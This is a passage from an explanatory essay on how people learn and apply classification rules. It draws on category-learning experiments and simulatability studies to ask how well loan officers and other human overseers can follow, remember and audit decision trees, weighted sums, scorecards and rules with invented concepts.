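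Edmunds, Milton and Wills (2015), in *Feedback can be superior to observational training*, had 80 participants sort lines that varied in length and tilt, without telling them the rule in advance. Half of the participants were given a conjunction category and half an information-integration category. Afterwards, everyone filled in a questionnaire about their strategy. Among those who described one, 44.8% of the conjunction group stated the correct rule. Nobody in the information-integration group described anything like the correct boundary. Its members reported single-feature rules and conjunctions equally often.

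Some of these people may have used the rules they reported, since a person who looked at only one feature could get about 75% of the lines right on either task. Others may have learned the slanted boundary and described it badly. In either case, an auditor who relied on their account would have a wrong description of the boundary.

The 44.8% figure also suggests that people sometimes find conjunctions, although only three of Rosedahl and colleagues' 13 uninstructed students ended up using one. The two experiments used different objects, spacing and measures of success, so the true rate for any given policy is unknown.

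### Did they learn the slanted boundary at all?

To show that people learn a boundary they can't state, researchers have to work out which boundary each person learned. They usually do this by fitting a few kinds of boundary to each person's answers, as Rosedahl and colleagues did. Several kinds can fit almost equally well, especially when the experiment includes few cases that they would classify differently.

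In *Identifying Strategy Use in Category Learning Tasks*, Donkin, Newell and colleagues (2014) tested how much this matters. They trained 62 students for 400 trials to sort lines into four groups separated by slanted boundaries, then had them sort another 249 lines. About half were new lines from parts of the sheet that training had largely left out, where a slanted boundary and a set of simple rules often give different answers. For these, the students saw only "Okay" instead of feedback, so that they couldn't learn from them.

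Donkin and colleagues then fitted 27 models to each student's answers. Fourteen were based on rules, 12 on information integration and one on guessing. They found clear evidence of information integration in 48% of the students and of rules in 29%, and couldn't tell for the remaining 23%. When they followed standard practice instead, with fewer rule models and no new lines, they classified 89% of the same students as information-integration users.

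Even the 48% depends on how heavily the comparison penalises models for extra adjustable parameters. All such comparisons apply some penalty, because a flexible model can fit almost any data. With a milder penalty that is also in common use, the number of clear information-integration users fell from 30 to 18 and the number of clear rule users rose from 18 to 34.

Accuracy on the training lines did little to distinguish these people. Students whose answers best fit the information-integration models averaged 79% correct, and those whose answers best fit the rule models averaged 76%. Yet some of them divided the unfamiliar parts of the sheet quite differently. Two reviewers could likewise get the same score on routine applications but disagree about what the model would do with an unusual one.

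In real experiments, nobody knows for certain which strategy a participant used. In *Due process in dual process*, Edmunds, Milton and Wills therefore simulated participants with strategies they had chosen, and tested whether the standard analysis could recover those strategies. On an information-integration task, the analysis identified only 48% of the simulated participants who used a conjunction, and misclassified 38% of them as using a slanted boundary. On a single-feature task, it misclassified 98% of the slanted-boundary users as single-feature users.

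These error rates depend on the simulated tasks and the amount of noise, so they can't be used directly to correct other experiments. But they cast some doubt on the last two columns of the table above. Of the 26 students who seemed to have learned the slanted boundary by the end, some may have used a conjunction that worked nearly as well. The accuracy scores and the finding that instruction helped with the conjunction don't depend on this analysis.

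### One learning system or two?

Critics of COVIS doubt that the difference between the tasks reveals two learning systems. Many of the supporting experiments compare a slanted boundary with a single-feature rule. The slanted boundary is harder to put into words, but it also requires attention to two features instead of one. Perhaps people have one learning system, and the slanted-boundary task is just more demanding.

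Edmunds and colleagues tested this in a 2015 experiment. Earlier work had found that people learned information-integration categories better when they guessed before seeing the answer than when they saw the answer first. For single-feature rules, the order made little difference. COVIS explains this well, since the procedural system learns from the reward that follows a response. But when Edmunds and colleagues replaced the single-feature rule with a conjunction, so that both tasks involved two features, guessing first helped about equally with both. In a second experiment with 40 people and an easier conjunction, people again learned better when they guessed first.

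This is useful for training, whatever it implies for COVIS. A new loan officer learning from old files should cover up each decision, guess it, and then check.

Ashby, Smith and Rosedahl (2019), in *Dissociations between rule-based and information-integration categorization*, replied to the critics. They argued that if one task is just harder, some measure of difficulty should predict how people do on both kinds of task. They tried 13 measures from psychology and machine learning, along with the error rate of an image-recognition network. Only two of the measures correctly predicted that the single-feature task would be easier than its rotated version. Across 17 earlier sets of results, mostly from information-integration tasks, those two accounted for only 18% and 2% of the variation in accuracy. The best measure accounted for 87%, but it predicted that the single-feature task and its rotated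 version would be equally hard.

Ashby and colleagues also pointed out that pigeons and rats learn the two tasks at the same rate, which would be odd if the slanted boundary were harder in itself. When experimenters used colour patches that varied in brightness and saturation, people did worst on one of the single-feature versions.

These are good arguments against the idea that difficulty is a fixed property of a category, but weaker ones against the idea of a single learning system in general. ALCOVE, the model that stores examples and shifts attention between features, has only one system, yet it can learn a single-feature boundary more easily than a slanted one because it can ignore the other feature. With colours, that advantage should shrink, as the exclusive-or advantage did.

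The effects of working memory are harder to explain with a single system. If the slanted boundary is the more difficult one, a distracting second task should harm learning it more, but several experiments found the opposite. Edmunds and colleagues report that this effect disappeared in a repeat of one such experiment once the researchers left out people who had failed to learn. In *The Effect of Concurrent Auditory Working Memory Task in Auditory Category Learning* (2025), which used sounds instead of discs, a working-memory task harmed both kinds of learning, and most participants seemed to use rules for both.

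The dispute over multiple systems continues. Minda and colleagues set out the case for them in a 2024 review. Edmunds, Wills and Milton later argued, in *Structure-based dissociations provide agnostic evidence to the multiple systems debate*, that experiments of this type don't favour either side. Donkin and colleagues concluded from their results that people use more than one strategy, and that some people do use rules, but they point out that two strategies needn't come from two separate systems.

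The instruction experiment also doesn't settle whether people have one learning system or two, even though COVIS predicted its results. There is a simpler reason why the instruction "more thick than tilted" didn't help, which is that people can't tell whether a stripe is more thick than it is tilted. Rosedahl and colleagues argue that ALCOVE should predict an equal benefit in both tasks, since both instructions tell students to attend to both features. They may be right about ALCOVE, but people would have trouble comparing thickness with tilt whether they had one learning system or two.

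### From striped discs to a table of numbers

This simpler reason matters a lot for oversight because many overseers read numbers from a table, such as an income of 30,000 and a debt of 15,000, and don't have to judge anything by eye.

Rosedahl and colleagues write that programming a robot to follow the information-integration instruction would be trivial if the robot could measure the width and tilt of the stripes. In the units they used, the rule is to multiply the number of pairs of light and dark stripes per degree of the viewer's visual field by 27 and add 13.25. The disc belongs to A if the stripes' angle from the horizontal, in degrees, is greater than the result. For a disc with two pairs per degree, the result is 67.25, so stripes at 70 degrees belong to A and stripes at 65 degrees to B. A student with a calculator and the two measurements could have scored 100%.

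The lender's weighted sum, income minus twice the debt, is also a slanted line. It doesn't count as an information-integration category once the officer has the figures and the formula, because income and debt are both amounts of money and the weight sets how much of one makes up for the other. Weights can also convert between features with different units. If a model counts each year in a job as worth 1,000 of income, the officer can convert the years to money and add them. The students with the discs had no such conversion rate.

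Some laboratory tasks that are also called "information integration" don't require people to compare unlike sensations. *Social incentives improve deliberative but not procedural learning in older adults* describes one with three relevant features, each scored as 1 or −1. An object belongs to group A if the total is above zero, which means that at least two of its three features score 1. That rule is easy to state, and the features are easy to count. People may still find such a rule hard to discover from examples, as the students with the two-out-of-three rule did, but there is no reason to think that telling them the rule would be pointless.

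The finding that instruction doesn't help with slanted boundaries should not be applied to overseers who have both the numbers and the weights. It probably does apply to overseers who have the numbers but only a vague description of the rule. "We consider your income in relation to your existing commitments" may be a true statement about a weighted sum, but it is no more usable than "more thick than tilted". Even with the applicant's figures, the officer still has to guess how much income offsets a given amount of commitments.

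Instruction should also help people apply a conjunction of numerical limits, and may well help more. The students had to discover where "thick" began, whereas a written policy can state that income must be at least 20,000 and debt below 10,000. An officer who has to work out the conjunction from past decisions has a harder job. People's habit of trying one feature at a time probably extends beyond striped discs, since learners in the experiments with shapes and bugs often settled on a single feature too. But none of these experiments used tables of figures, so it is unknown how strong the habit is with them.

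The disc experiments are a much closer match for overseers who look at images. A radiologist who checks a classifier's reading of a mammogram isn't given a number for how irregular a cluster of calcium deposits looks. Instruction can still help somewhat. Rosedahl and colleagues mention the rule that a patient needs further evaluation if there are five or more deposits in a cubic centimetre of tissue. The rule doesn't match an expert's judgement, but it does better than chance, and a beginner could apply it on the first day. They also expect that instructions could help by telling people where to look, since real images contain many irrelevant details and the discs had none.

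A loan officer with a full table and an exact formula may also rely on a feel for the boundary if 200 applications are waiting and there is no time for arithmetic. Long practice could have a similar effect. Ashby and Valentin describe studies in which people sorted discs for almost 14,000 trials over 23 sessions. By the end, the rule-based and information-integration groups were equally fast and accurate, and a distracting task no longer affected either group. But when the experimenters swapped the response keys, both groups were badly disrupted and had hardly recovered 600 trials later. It would be sensible to retest experienced reviewers after a model update, even if they have read the new rule, though swapping keys isn't the same as changing a lending policy.

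## Are rules or weighted sums easier to work through?

A loan officer with an applicant's figures and the lender's exact formula doesn't have to judge anything by eye, but still has to do the arithmetic. Suppose the lender now looks at six features. One applicant earns 34,000 a year and owes 9,000. She has spent three years in her job and five at her address, has missed two payments and has one other loan. The lender uses this weighted sum:

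| Feature | Her value | Weight | Value times weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income, in thousands | 34 | 0.8 | 27.2 |
| Debt, in thousands | 9 | −1.7 | −15.3 |
| Years in job | 3 | 1.2 | 3.6 |
| Missed payments | 2 | −4.5 | −9.0 |
| Years at address | 5 | 0.6 | 3.0 |
| Other loans | 1 | −2.5 | −2.5 |
| Total | | | 7.0 |

The lender approves anyone with a total of at least 5, so she gets the loan. The officer needs six multiplications, five additions and one comparison to work this out.

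Now suppose the lender uses a decision tree of depth three instead. The applicant's income is at least 20,000, her debt is below 10,000, and she has not missed more than three payments, so the tree's output is "approve". The officer makes three comparisons to reach this result and doesn't have to read the other four of the tree's seven questions.

The tree takes three steps and the sum takes twelve, and each of the tree's steps is easier. Most people can see at once that 9,000 is less than 10,000, but they have to think about 9 times 1.7. So an officer in a hurry might add up only the three largest contributions in the table. These total 2.9, which is below the threshold, so the officer would predict a rejection, but the three small contributions add 4.1 and reverse the decision.

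The tree's advantage is somewhat smaller when the officer has to say what would change the decision. Under the weighted sum, the applicant's score is 2.0 points above the cutoff and each extra thousand of debt lowers it by 1.7, so she could owe about 1,176 more before being rejected. The same division works for every other feature. In the tree, the officer can see that the answer to the debt question changes at 10,000, but has to follow the new branch to find out whether the decision changes too.

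### Following a model on a worksheet

Slack and colleagues tested how well people carry out such steps when shown the whole procedure. They recruited 1,000 people online and analysed the answers of the 930 who passed a simple addition check and said they had made a full effort. Each participant worked with a decision tree, a small neural network and a logistic regression, which is a weighted sum converted into a probability. The features had names like "a" and "b", so participants could not rely on subject knowledge.

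The tree was a flow chart. For the logistic regression, participants filled in a worksheet, multiplying across each line and then adding down the column. The neural network had similar worksheets, one page for each layer.

After working out the model's answer, participants had to say what it would be if one feature changed slightly. They could see their earlier calculations, but the worksheets had no blanks for redoing them.

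| Model | Correct on the original case | Correct after the change | Correct on both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision tree | 77% | 77% | 64% |
| Logistic regression | 64% | 62% | 46% |
| Small neural network | 60% | 54% | 36% |

Guessing would score 50% on each question and 25% on both. Participants clearly did best on the trees. On the original case, the gap between logistic regression and neural networks could easily be due to chance. After the change, participants did no better on neural networks than they might have by guessing.

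Participants did badly on the weighted sums even with every step in front of them. If each participant had either worked out the answer correctly or guessed, a score of 64% would mean that only about 27% had worked it out, compared with 54% for trees. In practice, some participants fit neither group, because people who make an arithmetic mistake often still get a total on the right side of the threshold. Still, a lender shouldn't assume that staff can apply a formula just because they have it in print.

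The worksheet also made the weighted sum harder than necessary. In the last step, participants had to calculate 1 / (1 + 2.7^(−total)), which the instructions suggested typing into a search engine, and answer "yes" if the result was above 0.5. But the result is above 0.5 exactly when the total is above zero, so they could have just checked whether the total was positive. Some participants probably made mistakes in this extra step, so the experiment may exaggerate the advantage of trees.

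### Is there a limit of 100 operations?

Slack and colleagues counted elementary operations to get a measure of difficulty that would work for any type of model. In a tree, each question takes three operations: fetching the feature's value, checking whether the path has ended, and making the comparison. Reaching the end takes two more. The applicant's path above has three questions, so it counts as 11 operations, although the officer would probably call it three steps.

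People took longer as the number of operations rose, and a few spent more than half an hour on a neural network. For trees, accuracy clearly fell as the number of operations rose, but the other two types of model showed no clear trend.

Participants consistently failed on the largest neural networks, which led Slack and colleagues to suggest that people may struggle with models of more than 100 operations. They say this needs further investigation, because only neural networks had counts that high. They had left out trees and logistic regressions of that size, which might have been too large to display. Participants may have failed because there were too many steps, or because of something particular to neural networks, such as having to carry results from one page to the next. A path of 33 yes-or-no questions would also exceed 100 operations. It would be tedious to follow, but the experiment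 gives no reason to think people couldn't do it.

A simple count also treats all operations as equally hard. Virgolin, De Lorenzo and colleagues (2020), in *Learning a Formula of Interpretability to Learn Interpretable Formulas*, tested this by asking 334 people multiple-choice questions about randomly generated formulas. Some questions asked for a formula's output, and others asked about its behaviour, such as whether it could be negative. The researchers then fitted a score that combines how often people were right with how confident they felt:

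score = 79.1 − 0.2 × size − 0.5 × operations − 3.4 × non-arithmetic operations − 4.5 × nested non-arithmetic operations

A formula's size is its total number of variables, constants and operations. Adding another variable lowers the score by 0.9 points, because it increases the size by two and the number of operations by one. Taking a cosine lowers the score by 4.1 points, or by 8.6 if it is applied to a square root. The kind of operation affects the score much more than the number of operations.

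By this formula, a weighted sum of three features scores 74.4 and one of six features scores 69.0, so doubling the number of features lowers the score only slightly. These scores are a rough guide at best, because the survey's formulas had no more than four variables and mostly simple constants, and the score accounts for only about half of the variation in the answers. Virgolin and colleagues also recruited mainly through university departments and online, including a mathematics forum, so their respondents may have been more comfortable with formulas than most loan officers.

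### Trees and weights without a worksheet

People who oversee a model rarely fill in a worksheet for each decision. Participants in Bin Rawshan and colleagues' experiment also had no worksheet when they predicted a neural network's decisions about wines and mushrooms. They saw each case, sometimes with an explanation, and answered however they liked. One group's explanations were small decision trees, another's were sets of weights, and a third group got one or the other at random.

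Each of the 340 participants made 40 predictions. They then tried 40 times to flip the network's decision by changing one feature as little as possible, a task called counterfactual simulation. Another 300 people failed the comprehension questions at the start, so the results cover only those who could read the explanations.

| Task | With a tree | With weights |
|---|---|---|
| Predicting decisions on mushrooms, explanation visible | 78.7% | 65.6% |
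| Predicting decisions on wine, explanation hidden | 63.9% | 72.3% |
| Flipping decisions on wine | 26.8% | 43.6% |

People did better with the tree when reading off decisions about mushrooms. They did better with weights on wine, both when predicting from memory and when flipping a decision. There was no significant difference between the two for flipping decisions about mushrooms.

The size of the explanation had no significant effect. Some participants had a tree of depth two and others a tree of depth three, while the sums had either three or six weights. Size may still matter, because the experiment had only about 28 people for each combination of dataset, explanation and size, and could have missed a modest effect. The range of sizes was also narrow, since the larger tree required at most one more comparison and people with six weights could ignore the smallest ones.

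### How people reason with them

Before the main experiment, Bin Rawshan and colleagues asked 24 students to think aloud while doing the same tasks. When the students could see the tree, they followed the path from the top, as the officer did above. When it was hidden, they tried to follow the path in their heads and sometimes recalled the wrong feature or threshold.

When using weights, some students multiplied only the values that seemed important, then estimated whether the total was positive. This worked badly when the total was close to zero.

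Other students hardly used the numbers. They remembered which features counted for or against a decision, looked at the on-screen bars showing how high each value was, and formed an overall impression. A loan officer doing this might think that the applicant's income is good, her debt is moderate, and her missed payments are a worry, but that she will probably get the loan.

To flip a decision, students with a tree usually moved one feature just past a threshold, either at the top of the tree or at the end of the path. Students with weights could work backwards from the total, like the officer who divided 2.0 by 1.7, or pick a feature with a large weight and move it until they felt the decision would change. Students with either explanation sometimes repeated a change they had made before, which was quick, but a change that flips one case may not flip the next.

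### A simulated user

Bin Rawshan and colleagues built these strategies into a computer model of a person, called CoXAM (Cognitive XAI-Adaptive Model; XAI means explainable AI). It has a memory, a way of turning evidence into a decision, and a way of choosing between strategies.

In CoXAM's memory, a weight is one item. A question in a tree takes several, since the person has to remember the feature, the threshold and where each answer leads. An item gets stronger with each use and fades with time. Leaving aside random noise and mix-ups between similar items, its strength is

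ln(1/√t₁ + 1/√t₂ + …)

where each t is the number of seconds since one of the uses. An item used 4 and 100 seconds ago has a strength of ln(0.5 + 0.1), or about −0.5. An item used only once, 100 seconds ago, has a strength of about −2.3. If the strength is below the person's threshold for recall, they can't remember the item.

Trees are harder to remember, perhaps partly because people get less practice with the lower questions. Everyone who follows a tree answers the top question, but if cases are spread evenly, each question on the bottom level of a depth-three tree comes up in only one case in four. Each weight in a sum applies to every case, so people have more chances to practise it.

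For rough arithmetic, the strength of the evidence is the absolute value of the total divided by the sum of the absolute values of the contributions. It is 1 if every contribution has the same sign and 0 if they cancel out. For the applicant above, treating the threshold as a contribution of −5, it is 2.0 divided by 65.6, or about 0.03, so a simulated officer would take a long time to decide her case and would then choose almost at random.

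CoXAM chooses a strategy by weighing each strategy's chance of a correct answer against the time it takes. It allows one second for reading an item and two for each mental calculation. At that rate, the multiplications and additions in the six-feature sum would take 22 seconds, so ignoring some features or skipping the arithmetic altogether is often the better strategy.

The researchers fitted CoXAM to each participant's answers in the prediction task, and its average accuracy in each condition was then typically within about 2 percentage points of people's. It describes these participants well, but the experiment didn't test whether it could predict how a new group would do. In the condition with mushrooms and a decision tree, a much simpler model that followed the tree and made occasional random errors did slightly better than CoXAM on a measure that penalises extra parameters.

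CoXAM is still useful for comparing strategies, which are hard to observe directly in people. These are its simulated accuracies for the prediction task:

| Strategy | Mushrooms, visible | Mushrooms, hidden | Wine, visible | Wine, hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follow the tree | 74.6% | 63.2% | 72.1% | 65.5% |
| Rough arithmetic with weights | 64.6% | 60.9% | 48.6% | 49.1% |
| Overall impression from weights | 49.4% | 56.1% | 75.5% | 73.5% |

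Rough arithmetic was no better than guessing for wine, where an overall impression was the best strategy. For mushrooms, arithmetic was the better way to use the weights. Bin Rawshan and colleagues attribute the difference to the mushroom numbers being easier to multiply and add.

The overall-impression strategy also worked almost as well after the explanation was removed. In CoXAM, a person using this strategy takes only the direction of each weight from the explanation. They start by treating all the weights as equally large, then adjust them whenever they see the network's actual answer. If real people do the same, they learn roughly how much each feature matters from the cases rather than by memorising the weights.

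### Why the studies disagree

Slack and colleagues found trees easier than weighted sums on every task, but Bin Rawshan and colleagues found that which was easier depended on the task and the data. Earlier comparisons of rules and weights, including Hase and Bansal's, also gave mixed results.

One likely reason is that the worksheets prescribed a method. Participants had to write down every product and add them up, and were also supposed to work out the final probability. Bin Rawshan and colleagues' participants could instead form an overall impression and improve it with feedback, which seems to have worked well for wine.

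It also mattered whether people had to remember the model. Slack and colleagues kept it in view throughout, which favors trees. When Bin Rawshan and colleagues removed it in some trials, the tree's advantage on mushrooms disappeared.

People may not realise how much of a rule they have forgotten. Emergency doctors use short decision rules to judge whether an injured patient needs a scan. Kharel, Zadro and colleagues (2023), in *Awareness and use of five imaging decision rules for musculoskeletal injuries*, reviewed 39 studies of such rules. In one, 89% of emergency physicians said that the rules for ankle injuries were easy to remember. In another, medical students and residents averaged only 27 to 43 out of 100 for knowledge of the same rules. They were less experienced, so the results don't contradict each other. But in a five-question test on the rules for knee injuries, only 2% of physicians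 answered everything correctly, while 79% got exactly one question wrong. Someone who forgets one condition can still handle most patients, and may not notice the mistake until they see a patient whose result depends on that condition.

The studies also differed in what participants had to predict. Slack and colleagues asked for the output of the model participants were shown. In the later experiment, participants had to predict the output of the neural network behind the surrogates, so someone who followed a surrogate perfectly would still score only 90%. If mistakes are equally likely on all cases, the mushroom tree's score of 78.7% means that people followed it correctly about 86% of the time. For the wine tree, the figure is 81%. Both are higher than the 77% in Slack and colleagues' experiment, but those participants hadn't passed a test on reading trees, and their trees had no limit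 on depth.

The surrogates probably also explain much of the difference on the flipping task. A surrogate that matches the network on most ordinary cases can still misplace the boundary slightly. Moving a wine just past the tree's threshold flips the tree's decision but not necessarily the network's. When CoXAM's simulated users tried this with the tree in view, they flipped the tree's decision 61% of the time and the network's only 33%. When they worked backwards from the weights, they flipped the weighted sum's decision 57% of the time and the network's 47%.

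The simulated participants were at least as good at changing the tree's output as the weighted sum's, but the tree matched the network's boundary less closely. If the same is true of real participants, their low score with trees on wine doesn't show that trees are hard to reason about. A lender whose actual model is a tree wouldn't have this problem, because crossing the tree's boundary would change the real decision.

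The two explanations also suited different data. The mushroom data had more nonlinear relationships, and its tree had two fewer endings than the wine tree. On data like this, a tree can be both easier to follow than a weighted sum and closer to what the network does.

Some data suit a combination of rules and weighted sums. Bo and colleagues tried this with their house prices, using one question to choose between two sets of weights. For houses under 2,500 square feet, each extra thousand square feet added $95,000 to the estimate, and for larger houses it added $215,000. With a single set of weights, the estimates differed from those of the complex model by $68,400 on average. With two independent sets, the difference fell to $48,500. Working out a price took only one extra comparison, but people had twice as many weights to remember. The researchers also tried keeping the two sets as similar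 as possible, so that people could learn one set and a few adjustments, which raised the average difference to $53,800.

### Making the arithmetic easier

A lender can also keep the weighted sum but avoid multiplication by using a scorecard, which gives a few points for each condition a person meets. Banks and hospitals often use scorecards. *How Simple Can It Get?* (Lumadjeng, Birbil and Acar, 2026) simplifies equations that predict loan defaults and fraud.

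In one worked example, a scorecard gives a credit-card customer 5 points for using a lot of their available credit, 3 for a short time in employment and 1 for being young. It flags anyone with at least 6 points as likely to default. A customer who meets the first two conditions has 8 points and is flagged. An even simpler version, called a tally, flags anyone who meets at least two of the three conditions.

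The tally is a two-out-of-three rule, the kind that students had trouble learning from examples. When the rule is written down, applying it only requires counting to three. But the tally and the scorecard can give different results. A young customer who has been employed for a short time meets two conditions and fails the tally, but has only 4 points on the scorecard, too few to fail it.

Simplifying a model in this way can make it much less accurate. One of the original equations used 42 features of a loan. When Lumadjeng and colleagues cut these to seven, its score for picking out defaulters only fell from 0.886 to 0.885, on a scale where a random ordering would score about 0.10 and a perfect one 1. When they turned the seven features into yes-or-no conditions, the score fell to 0.329 for the scorecard and 0.300 for the tally. They split each feature at its median, so a scorecard with carefully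 chosen cutoffs might do much better. But an officer who applied this one perfectly would often disagree with the original equation about which loans were riskier.

A description in words kept more of the accuracy, with a score of 0.642. It began "Predict default when total interest received is high" and covered the other features in the same way. In a small survey, people who worked in finance or risk preferred this version 57% of the time and the scorecard or tally 29% of the time. AI researchers preferred the scorecard or tally 72% of the time.

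The description looks like seven conditions joined by "and", but the model behind it multiplies and divides the features. The description doesn't give the thresholds or explain how to combine the features, so an officer couldn't use it to work out a decision. "More thick than tilted" has the same weakness. The survey's comprehension questions wouldn't have revealed this, because they covered only how a feature affected the prediction. Between 92% and 100% of the answers were correct for every version, including the equation.

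People can make mistakes even with a well-established scorecard. In many hospitals, staff score each of a patient's vital signs and add up the points to see whether the patient needs urgent attention. Clifton, Clifton and colleagues (2015), in *‘Errors’ and omissions in paper-based early warning scores*, checked the charts of 200 patients on a surgical ward where staff had used such a system, covering five vital signs, for more than a year. Of the 13,079 chart entries with all the measurements and points filled in, 16.9% contained a mistake. Staff missed 30% of the alerts that these entries should have triggered.

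Of the 2,212 entries with mistakes, only 98 were wrong solely because staff added the points incorrectly. In the rest, staff gave at least one vital sign the wrong number of points, which they could have avoided by comparing the measurement with the ranges on the chart.

The mistakes were also concentrated where they could do the most harm. While a patient's total stayed at zero for several entries in a row, staff got only 3.0% of those entries wrong. When the total then changed, they got the first new entry wrong 55.3% of the time. A test on mostly stable patients would have revealed almost none of this problem.

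Some of the mistakes may have reflected good judgement. When staff wrongly recorded a score too low to trigger an alert, the patient's next set of measurements was below the alert level 73.2% of the time, compared with 45.8% after a correctly recorded alert. Clifton and colleagues think staff were noticing signs of improvement or decline that the score didn't include.

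## Can combined features be repackaged into simpler rules?

If staff struggle to work out a weighted sum, the lender can replace it with a decision tree that approximates the sum by testing one feature at a time. Alternatively, a computer can combine the features beforehand, so that staff only compare one number with a threshold. Both changes can make individual decisions much easier to follow. But income and debt still affect the decision jointly, and auditors have to find out how.

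### A slanted line made of steps

Suppose a lender wants to approve everyone who earns more than they owe, and applicants' incomes and debts are spread evenly between zero and 100,000. On a graph with income on the horizontal axis and debt on the vertical, the boundary is the diagonal from bottom left to top right. Rescaling both axes to run from 0 to 1 simplifies the calculation and keeps the boundary at y = x.

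A question about a single feature can only cut the square with an upright or a level line. To imitate the diagonal, a tree can divide the square into k upright strips of equal width and use one threshold on y in each strip, halfway between the heights at which the diagonal enters and leaves it. The threshold then crosses the diagonal in the middle of the strip. On each side of the crossing is a small right-angled triangle where the tree gives the wrong answer. Both short sides of the triangle have length 1/(2k), so its area is

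½ × 1/(2k) × 1/(2k) = 1/(8k²)

Each of the k strips has two triangles, so the total error is 2k × 1/(8k²) = 1/(4k). Moving a threshold up or down increases the error, because one triangle grows by more than the other shrinks.

| Strips | Leaves (endings of the tree) | Questions in the whole tree | Questions per applicant | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 25% |
| 2 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 12.5% |
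| 4 | 8 | 7 | 3 | 6.25% |
| 8 | 16 | 15 | 4 | 3.1% |
| 32 | 64 | 63 | 6 | 0.8% |

Halving the error takes twice as many leaves but only one more question per applicant. The tree with eight leaves amounts to this policy:

| Income | Approve if debt is below |
|---|---|
| below 25,000 | 12,500 |
| 25,000 to 50,000 | 37,500 |
| 50,000 to 75,000 | 62,500 |
| 75,000 or more | 87,500 |

A loan officer can apply this without arithmetic. Someone who earns 60,000 and owes 55,000 belongs in the third row and gets the loan. But the officer wouldn't learn from this case that the lender wants to compare income with debt. An applicant who earns 24,000 can owe up to 12,500, while one who earns 26,000 can owe up to 37,500, so an extra 2,000 of income allows an extra 25,000 of debt. Between 26,000 and 49,000, extra income makes no difference. These jumps are side effects of the strips, but an officer explaining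 to applicants what would change the outcome would have to present them as policy.

The limits in this example are so regular that a careful reader might guess the rule behind them, but a tree learned from data will usually have uneven strips and may test income first in one branch and debt first in another. Checking the balance between the two features also takes more work in a tree than in a weighted sum. If the lender decided that debt should count double, it would change one number in the weighted sum but all four limits in the tree. An auditor who suspects that the model gives debt the wrong weight has to infer that weight from the same four limits.

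The tree grows quickly as features are added. If the correct debt limit is the average of an applicant's income and savings, the tree has to divide incomes and savings into k × k blocks and give each block its own limit. The error is then 1/(6k). With 16 divisions each way, the error is about 1% and the tree has 512 leaves, whereas the original diagonal needs 50 leaves for 1% error. Each prediction still takes only nine questions, three times as many as with the eight-leaf tree, but the tree is 64 times as large.

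### One threshold on a new feature

The lender could instead calculate a new feature for every applicant, debt minus income, and reject anyone whose value is zero or more. The diagonal becomes a single threshold, so a tree with one question makes no errors. An applicant who earns 24,000 and owes 13,000 has a value of −11,000 and gets the loan, although the eight-leaf tree would have rejected them.

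A computer can do the same with the six-feature sum from the previous section. The officer would see only the applicant's total, 7.0, and the threshold, 5, and would make one comparison instead of twelve steps. But the officer could no longer say how much more debt the applicant could take on, because that depends on the weight for debt, which the total doesn't show.

Any classifier with two outputs can become a single-feature rule in this way. A lender can call a neural network's output the "risk score" and reject anyone who scores above 0.5. A simple last step therefore doesn't show that people understand the model. They also need to know what goes into the new feature and whether the calculation is right. The hospital staff who scored patients' vital signs had an equally simple last step, but made many mistakes before they reached it.

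People may also dislike questions that combine features. Lage and colleagues cite a 2004 study by Hayete and Bienkowska, which found that users preferred decision trees that ask about one feature at a time. But this preference is weak evidence of which trees they would use more accurately.

Inductive logic programming, in which a computer learns logical rules from examples, has a similar technique called predicate invention. *Inductive logic programming at 30* (2020) illustrates it with a program that learns what a grandparent is from facts about mothers and fathers. Without a new concept, the program needs four rules, one each for a mother's mother, a mother's father, a father's mother and a father's father. If it first invents a concept that covers both mothers and fathers, it needs two rules to define that concept and one to define a grandparent. For great-grandparents, it would need three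 rules instead of eight.

The program might call its new concept "inv", and the reader has to work out that this means "parent". According to *Predicate Renaming via Large Language Models* (2025), unnamed concepts can make long sets of rules much harder to understand. It proposes having language models suggest names, which worked in most of the tests.

Everyone knows what a parent is, so that name is easy to check. But a credit model might invent a concept that covers people who have moved house twice and people who have missed one payment. A language model could name this "unstable circumstances", and an auditor might accept the name without asking why the two groups belong together. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) points out that formal checks can establish that a new concept is consistent with the stated premises, but not that it corresponds to anything real.

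### Rules with new concepts in them

In *Human Evaluation of Models Built for Interpretability*, Lage, Chen and colleagues (2019) measured how new concepts affect people's ability to follow rules. They recruited 900 people online for the six experiments about aliens' meals and medicines, 150 for each. For each topic, one experiment varied the length of the rule set, another varied the new concepts in it, and a third varied how often the same terms appeared.

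Participants chose something suitable for an alien, checked a suggestion, or said whether changing one fact about the alien would change whether the suggestion was correct. Lage and colleagues told them to put accuracy first and speed second. Only 367 people remained in the analysis. Almost all of the others had failed the practice questions, so the results apply to people who could already handle logical rules fairly well.

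In these experiments, a new concept was a combination of conditions that appeared in more than one rule. A lender might have the following two rules:

- Approve a car loan if the applicant has either three years in the job or five at the address, and debt below 10,000.
- Approve a home loan if the applicant has either three years in the job or five at the address, and income above 40,000.

The lender could leave these rules as they are, or it could define "settled" once, as three years in the job or five years at the address, and use that word in both rules. Lage and colleagues tested both ways of presenting a concept.

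| Change to the rules | Range | Effect on the time to a correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| More new concepts | 1 to 5 | about 6 seconds longer per concept |
| More rules | 2 to 10 | about 1 second longer per rule |
| More terms in each rule's outcome | 2 to 5 | about 2 seconds longer per term |
| More appearances of the same term | 2 to 5 | 1 to 2 seconds longer per appearance, not statistically significant |
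| Concepts written out in the rules instead of named separately | | 8 seconds shorter for meals, 13 for medicines |

Over the whole range, new concepts could add about 20 seconds and extra length about 10. The effect of new concepts was statistically significant for both subjects, but the effect of length was significant for only one.

People took longer to answer when concepts had their own names and definitions. Lage and colleagues had expected the opposite, since the individual rules were shorter. People also rated the rules with separate definitions as harder to use, although this difference was clear for only one of the two subject areas. In an earlier set of experiments by the same group, *How do Humans Understand Explanations from Machine Learning Systems?* (2018), people also took longer, by about 15 and 12 seconds.

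None of the changes had a clear effect on accuracy. The estimates slightly favoured separate definitions. If people answered 80% of questions correctly with them, the estimates imply 76% or 77% with the concepts written out. A difference this small could easily be chance. The times in the table include only correct answers, so separate definitions could have made people both slower and a little more accurate.

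The design also gave named concepts few opportunities to help. Participants had to evaluate every concept in every question, so they could never skip a definition. Each name appeared only twice after its definition, and the alien changed with every question. By Boolean complexity, which counts mentions, a two-condition concept used in two rules takes four mentions when written out. Naming it takes five: two for the conditions, one for the name in the definition, and two for the name in the rules. If ten rules use the concept, it takes 20 mentions written out and 13 with a name.

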